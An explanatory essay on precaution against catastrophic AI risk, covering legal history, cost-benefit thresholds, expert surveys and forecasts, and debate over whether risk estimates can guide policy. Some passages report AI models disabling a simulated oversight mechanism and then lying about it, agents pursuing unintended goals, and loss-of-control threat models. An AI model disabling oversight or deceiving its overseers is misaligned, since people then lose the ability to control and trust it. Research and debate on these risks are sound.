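# Precaution against AI catastrophe and how academic debate shapes it

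## What precaution means and how it came to be asked of AI

To take a precaution is to act against a possible harm before anyone has established that it will occur. A household does this when it buys a smoke detector, and a government does it when it withdraws a food additive while toxicologists are still arguing about the evidence. Some researchers and governments now think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill millions of people or do lasting damage to the institutions that societies rely on. Others find the idea implausible. Governments therefore face the question of what to do about a disaster that many experts think is possible but whose likelihood nobody can reliably measure. Diplomats and lawyers had worked on a version of this question, mostly in connection with pollution, for decades before it was asked about AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

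### Catastrophe, risk and uncertainty

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths or the lasting breakdown of institutions. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) puts the threshold at ten million deaths, together with serious damage to human well-being worldwide. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.) An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

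How well people can judge the probability of an outcome is separate from how bad it would be. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) uses a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk and uncertainty. Risk, in the narrow sense, covers cases such as roulette, where people can list the outcomes and give each a probability. In Knightian uncertainty, people can still list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Knight's contemporary John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the rate of interest twenty years ahead. A forecaster can always produce a number, but people may have no reason to rely on it. Sunstein borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on it.

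Bounded uncertainty lies between the two. People know only that a probability falls within a range. For example, a mechanic might be able to tell the buyer of a used car only that the gearbox has between a 10% and a 20% chance of failing this year. Sunstein points out that with a range as narrow as 1.99% to 2%, the buyer is practically dealing with risk, while with one as wide as 1% to 99%, the buyer knows next to nothing.

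Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal models that would generate them, or even the list of possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition. A teenager choosing a profession to last forty years is in a similar position, since economists dispute how technology will change the work and the teenager cannot yet tell how much money will matter compared with free time. Finally, in plain ignorance, people do not know what kinds of harm to look for. Families who bought refrigerators in the 1930s had no reason to suspect that the coolant would damage the ozone layer.

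Problems can fall into several of these categories at once and move between them as knowledge improves, which makes AI hard to place. Experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them, so AI looks more like a case of deep uncertainty than Knight's simpler case. The category matters because the usual method of multiplying each outcome by its probability can't be used without probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed substitutes, such as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

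Lawyers make a related distinction between prevention and precaution. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, cites the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich for the idea that prevention means managing a risk, while precaution means managing the wait for better scientific information. The two are hard to separate in practice because science always leaves some doubt.

### From German air pollution law to a general principle

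The precautionary principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, traces it to the drafting of air pollution law in the 1970s. It entered international agreements with the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mentions precautionary measures in its preamble. Two years later, ministers from the North Sea states accepted that dangerous substances might call for controls before anyone had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. By 1990 they had committed to acting against persistent, toxic substances even where no scientific evidence proved a link.

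The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) took the idea to governments worldwide, in milder words. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The principle rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so a government that postpones a measure because it costs too much can still claim to be following it.

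In January 1998, a much smaller meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, produced a more demanding text. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting. According to its own account, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants included treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists. They agreed that threats of harm to health or the environment call for precautionary measures even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". This is close to Rio, without the conditions about cost and severity. But they also wanted precaution in "all human endeavors", and they moved the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. A company with a new solvent would have to show that it is harmless, whereas ordinarily an injured neighbour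 has to prove that the solvent did the damage. The participants also asked that the process be open and democratic, and that it examine every alternative, including no action.

Rio and Wingspread are the usual examples of the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. In the weak form, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In the strong form, an activity must stop, or may not start, until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The strong form predates Rio, since the UN's World Charter for Nature declared in 1982 that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Bourguignon also describes a middle reading, in which uncertainty justifies action even if the link between cause and effect is not fully established, and ranks the legal texts by how much evidence they require before action. Rio requires the most, Sweden's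 environmental code and France's environmental charter require rather less, and the North Sea ministers' 1990 declaration requires the least. Bourguignon reports that most experts agree the principle does not by itself dictate any particular measure, such as a ban.

In the European Union the principle is binding law, although the treaties never define it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced it, and Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now lists it among the principles of environmental policy. The EU's courts then extended it beyond the environment. In 1998 the Court of Justice applied it to human health, in judgments on mad cow disease. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about the authorisation of medicines, the EU's lower court described it as a general principle of Community law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential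 risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones. In that case, and in separate cases about antibiotics in animal feed, the judges found that authorities could be obliged, not just permitted, to take precautionary measures.

The European Commission had tried to set limits on the principle's use in a formal communication in 2000. According to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, authorities must first identify a potentially adverse effect, evaluate the available data and establish how uncertain the science is. Their measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as the science develops. The Commission took a position between Rio and Wingspread on the burden of proof.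 Authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide this case by case. The principle's legal status is weaker outside the EU, and lawyers still dispute whether it is a general principle of international law.

### How AI might cause a catastrophe

People have worried about machines since at least the Victorian era, when the writer Samuel Butler, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, wanted "war to the death" against them. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener later raised the possibility that people might lose control of what they had built. Governments took up the matter much later. In 2023, a year of widely signed open letters on AI risk, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned an international assessment of the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety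 Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, and made no policy recommendations. They say policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lead to ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

One way AI could lead to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses it to do deliberate harm that would otherwise be beyond their skill or reach. Biological weapons are a central worry because general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The tests did not show that a novice would succeed, and Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to assess how far material obstacles still stand in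 the way. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders use the same tools, and it is not yet clear whether they or the attackers gain more.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. A system would need the capability to undermine control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other machines. It would also need a propensity to use that capability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform. The propensity can arise without malice, because training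 on examples and feedback may give a model a goal its developers never intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Sotala and Yampolskiy add a theoretical argument, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a powerful system could endanger people simply by being indifferent to them. Laboratory tests have shown some signs of this sort of behaviour. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early forms of the relevant capabilities, but not at the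 level needed for loss of control. They also reported that the length of tasks agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

AI could gradually damage institutions even without an attacker or a deceptive machine. Governments, hospitals and companies could hand over more and more decisions because AI does the work faster or more cheaply, until the people nominally in charge can no longer check the results or manage without the system. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and discuss it only briefly. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how this might happen with APACHE, a computer program that advises doctors. As the profession comes to trust the program, following its advice becomes routine and challenging it becomes harder, until its advice may in effect determine clinical decisions. They also mention that AGI could give overwhelming military,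 economic or political power to whichever group controls it. The available evidence concerns individuals. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. It is still conjecture that effects like these could lead to the failure of a health service or government.

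### From doing nothing to a ban

Academics had proposed most of the possible responses well before governments took an interest. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey first appeared in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it in 2015. The societal proposals it covers range from ignoring the problem to outlawing the technology.

People who favored doing nothing had different reasons. The computing pioneers Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, too valuable to use on unlikely futures. Some writers expected AGI but saw no special danger in it, and a few, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, suggested that it might not matter if machines destroyed humanity. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize these reasons as four propositions and argue that a person must confidently believe at least one of them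 to ignore the problem completely: AGI is very remote, it poses no major risk, very little effective work is possible yet, or the destruction of humanity would not matter.

Other writers proposed letting AGI arrive and adapting society to it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a legal framework that humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding, so that people could keep their property and live on it, much as pensioners do now. The roboticist Hans Moravec favoured taxation to support the human population, along with laws requiring AGIs to be safe and subservient. Moravec was also among those who wanted to improve people instead, so that they could keep pace with AGIs, in the extreme case by "uploading" their minds to computers.

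The proposals to regulate research come closest to the precautionary principle, though their proponents seldom describe them that way. Yampolskiy had suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that would forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. The lawyer Grant Wilson outlined a treaty, the most detailed scheme in the survey. If a body of experts agreed that a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate it or even prohibit it for a time. Expert concern, well short of proof, would thus be a trigger, an event fixed in advance that obliges a government to act. The legal scholar John McGinnis preferred that governments leave AGI research unregulated and fund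 work on safety. Bostrom's idea of differential technological progress combines the two approaches by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

Enforcement would be hard, and some suggestions for it were drastic. The researcher Carl Shulman considered whether early AI could analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping to make sure nobody was secretly building more advanced AI.

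The last group of proposals in the survey are to give up the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought it might be necessary to abandon at least some aspects of AGI research. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues considered a ban, either permanent or until society found a way to settle conflicts between human and robot values. A ban that lasts until a condition is met is a moratorium, and this one would in effect apply the strong precautionary principle. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he later stopped believing this could work. The essayist Gwern Branwen observed that advanced chips are easy to regulate because they come from a small number of expensive factories. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves supported regulation in general, without being sure which kind, and did not consider giving up the technology viable.

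They also thought AGI was unlikely to be regulated soon, because mainstream academics did not see it as a serious threat. That has changed. In 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were still voluntary when the 2026 assessment came out, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. By December 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories had called for slower development, and governments were still discussing which common safeguards to adopt.

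## How likely a catastrophe must be to justify precaution

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, most people would ignore a 1% chance of rain but refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk from AI fearmongering.

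Price takes part of the argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists, like anyone else deciding under uncertainty, are responsible for considering what happens if they are wrong. Emergency doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one real case could be fatal. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that those who want to set aside the concern about AI need a far stronger case than those who want to look into it, because a false alarm would waste effort, while a wrongly dismissed warning could kill everyone.

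Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in a booster rocket had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers later told the inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

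Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, based on airline safety. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

The comparison is loose, as Price admits, and it treats studying a danger and halting an industry as the same decision. Studying a danger is cheap, so even a remote possibility justifies it. Halting an industry is expensive, and people would lose whatever good the industry might have done. Price establishes that a low probability is no excuse for ignoring AI risk, but the argument can't show which measures are worth taking. That requires comparing what each measure would achieve with the money and benefits people would give up.

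### The break-even condition

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. On average, then, a society that does nothing can expect to lose *pL*. A precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability by *d*, from *p* to *p* − *d*. The society now pays *C* and can expect to lose (*p* − *d*)*L*. It comes out ahead if *C* is smaller than *dL*, or in other words if

*d* > *C*/*L*.

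If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million for this example, the loss *L* is $8,000 trillion. For a safety programme whose cost *C* is $100 billion, *C*/*L* is 0.0000125, or 1 in 80,000. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than that.

The case for a measure depends on *d*, the reduction in risk that it achieves. A 10% risk of extinction doesn't justify paying for a programme that leaves the risk at 10%. The size of the risk matters mainly because it limits how large the reduction can be. If the risk is 5%, the programme has to remove only one part in 4,000 of it to pay for itself. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, it has to remove an eighth. If the risk is below 1 in 80,000, the programme can't pay for itself even if it eliminates the risk. A badly chosen measure could also increase the risk, in which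 case *d* is negative and the measure isn't justified even if it costs nothing.

Both *C* and *L* are debatable. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and using that figure would lower the threshold to 1 in 800,000. *C* has to include the benefits people forgo as well as the money they spend. If a restriction on AI delayed a cure for cancer by five years, the deaths in those years would belong in *C*.

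In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the United States. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

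The 5% figure assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones also built a model in which spending is less effective. In its main case, the risk is 1%, only half of it can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. According to the March 2025 draft, the best policy would then be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the break-even condition. At $10 million a life, a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good in the model, would return only about 40 cents each. The draft appears to count the full benefit of ten years of spending but the lost consumption of only one year. Jones's simpler calculation still holds, but it supports large budgets only if safety measures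 work considerably better than the model assumes.

In separate lecture slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept a risk of 33%. If extra income soon adds very little, the figure drops to 2% or less. That lower figure rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people who would otherwise die of cancer, for example, have less to lose by taking the risk. These calculations treat extinction only as a large number of individual deaths. People who also care whether humanity continues would accept a much smaller risk.

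### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so they have mostly asked people for their opinions. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

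Other respondents, chosen at random, received slightly different questions. When the question limited the cause to human inability to control AI systems, the median answer was 10%, twice the median when the question included all the ways AI could bring about the outcome. Losing control is one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

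Wording can have far bigger effects. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, describes an experiment by other researchers in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't.

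Worried researchers might also be keener to take part, and only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted responded. But the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. So the 5% is probably a fair picture of what AI researchers thought in 2023, though it is much less clear that they were in a position to know. AI has also changed a great deal since then. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher figure, a mean of 50.5%, from people who were asked a similar question before a public event at Harvard.

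Forecasting tournaments give participants more time and a reason to try. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting events such as elections and wars. They exchanged arguments for months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the AI experts' median forecasts were a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.1%.

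The institute then tried a smaller group of 22 people, whom it picked because they disagreed. All of them had agreed to listen to the other side. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The newest figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or two since the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026. This time the forecasters had to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table shows the median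 expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before anything on this scale could happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

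The difference between the two columns is these surveys' closest estimate of *d*, but it doesn't measure what a policy would achieve, because a world in which AI turns out to be hard to build may differ in many ways from one in which governments hold it back. The medians also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

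A third method is to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, a 20% chance that it then pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a 20% chance that people then fail to stop it. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Each probability must be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened, and the product covers only this one route to disaster.

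Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reached a best estimate of about 1.6% in this way, but warned that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are very uncertain. Imagine two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 50%. The average for each is 25.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 6.5%. But the true risk is 25% in one case out of four and at most 0.5% in the other three, so we most likely live in a fairly safe world even though the average is alarming. The average is still the right number to use for the break-even condition, because the dangerous case accounts for nearly all the expected loss. But it would be worth paying a lot to find out which case we are in.

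Some experts deny that the probability is low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 46% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records. They do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and lists like this select people known for their views. For anyone who accepts such numbers, Price's point about remote dangers does not apply, and the only question is which measures would help.

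Readers who ask a chatbot will probably be told that the risk is about 10%. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had almost certainly learned from human writing, including the published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

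### Whether governments can rely on the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard probability estimates of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for these estimates.

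Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past accidents of thousands of similar drivers. There is no such group of comparable cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often to expect a large one. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists.

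That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record proves very little about their judgement of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet do almost as well as the other on ordinary questions. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

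Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also discourage very low estimates, since a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

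In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replied that this principle would rule out many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and Tokson considers AI more uncertain than these but not different in kind. Tokson also appeals to maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities.

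Tokson argues that the estimates have a basis because, although extinction by AI may be unprecedented, there are precedents for its parts. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not want, including one that "sorted" a set of data by deleting it. Humans have driven less capable species to extinction, and so have invasive animals. A forecaster can use such examples to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply those probabilities.

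The examples show that each step could happen, but not how often it would. We can't infer the probability that AI would wipe out people from the fact that rats have wiped out island birds, and if three probabilities are guesses, their product is also a guess. Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% risk of extinction or something equivalent. Only one of the questions in the 2023 survey produced such a majority, and it was narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on whether the numbers are reliable.

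Probability estimates may still be useful. In a comment in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher named Englander suggests first finding the probability at which a policy would become worthwhile, and only then considering whether the risk is above or below it. A rough estimate may be enough for that comparison.

The $100 billion programme had to lower the risk by 1 in 80,000. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would support it if it removed a three-hundredth of the risk, while someone who accepts the AI experts' 3% would require less than a two-thousandth. Although their estimates differ by a factor of eight, they could easily agree about the programme. A long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion would have to lower the risk by 1 in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. That is about a twenty-fourth of a 3% risk and a third of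 a 0.38% risk. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, even removing the entire risk would not justify the halt. The unreliability of the estimates therefore matters a great deal for the most expensive measures and rather little for the cheap ones.

If Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the true risk may be one in a million, too low to justify even the cheaper programme, they would also be guessing at a probability, with no better foundation than the other guesses. Their claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk raises a similar difficulty. A reader commenting beneath their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

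Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's performance on particular tasks or its effect on jobs, where forecasters can build up a track record. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus also values track records but goes further. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the manager defends probabilities, alongside scenarios and verbal predictions, as a way to hold people to account for their claims about AI. Track records might even change whom we should believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. But Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an unofficial reference page, reports that in the 2022 tournament superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. People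 who underestimated the speed of AI progress may also have underestimated its dangers, although being right about progress doesn't prove that the experts are right about extinction.

### Harms that nobody has listed

All these estimates concern disasters that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry that advanced AI may also cause harms nobody has imagined. An official assessing a new medicine, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the medicine causes it. People also tend to assume that the worst that can happen is the worst that has happened, which the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

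They base their remedy on terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction for a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which customers are in the cloud's path and add up their claims.

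Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They even give the number of trains and passengers. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also revise their figures as real accidents and attacks occur. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the overall risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next story.

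The underlying mathematics treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in an otherwise fairly steady flow of gains and losses. The average yearly loss from one kind of catastrophe is the expected number per year multiplied by the average damage. An event that underwriters expect once in a thousand years, with damage of $50 billion, therefore adds $50 million to the average yearly loss. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history includes only the observed events, so it is too low. Each new story about a possible catastrophe moves an event from the third group to the second and gives it a value in the estimate.

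The method can also calm people down, because a specific story puts limits on an otherwise open-ended fear of AI-made plagues. The attack succeeds only if the terrorist obtains the right model, finds a laboratory, makes the substance and escapes notice, and an underwriter can see how many things have to go right. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the people who write the stories. They also want each story to show where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. This is perhaps the most useful part of the proposal, because it helps underwriters estimate how much a precaution would lower the risk.

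The underwriters would still lack data, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters apply to them too. An insurer can calculate the damage from an explosion in Atlanta much better than its probability. Even after a hundred stories, nobody can tell how many possibilities remain. Dark speculation can make a list of dangers longer and more concrete, and it can expose assumptions to criticism, but the probabilities of unprecedented events would still be guesses.

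### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even condition seems to have the alarming consequence that a large enough loss would justify almost any expense for a minute reduction in risk, because *C*/*L* shrinks as *L* grows. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. If there could be 10,000 trillion such people, and each life is again worth $1 million, lowering the risk by 1 in 100 billion would justify the $100 billion programme. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in risk would justify it.

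Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because the reward is infinite. They think such reasoning has persuaded many people in the AI safety community to put extinction above every other problem. It would also require governments to spend without limit on any threat that someone could describe as possibly fatal to humanity, including alien invasion.

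Leaving future generations out of the sum avoids this, as both the calculation with 8 billion lives and Jones's main case do. The loss is then finite, so some risks are too small to justify spending. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the measures are a fifth as effective as the main case assumes. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, and the best amount was zero in a third of the runs. If the draft does undercount the cost of spending, the true share is higher. A precaution against extinction can therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

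Leaving out future people is a moral choice that many would refuse to make. But tiny probabilities raise another problem, however many lives are at stake. Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion or raises it by the same amount. A ban in one country might prevent a disaster there or drive the work to a country with less careful developers. When the effect is that small, even its direction is a guess, so multiplying it by an enormous loss gives an enormous expected benefit that could just as easily be an enormous expected harm. An argument for a precaution needs some evidence that the measure would help, such as a test in which a safeguard stopped a dangerous model from doing harm.

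The objection also has less bearing on AI than it seems, because few people who have estimated the probability of catastrophe consider it tiny. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22 put it at about 1 in 800. Most homeowners insure their houses against fire, though a typical house is less likely than that to burn down in a given year.

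## Decision rules when probabilities are missing

People who can't say even roughly how far a measure would lower the risk can't use the break-even condition and need another rule. The best known is maximin, to which Tokson appeals. A person who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the other outcomes.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) retells a 2006 example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to a gift of $100 or to being shot. Option B leads either to a gift of $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million might well take A. Without any idea of the odds, they would do better to take B, which is also the maximin choice.

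### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

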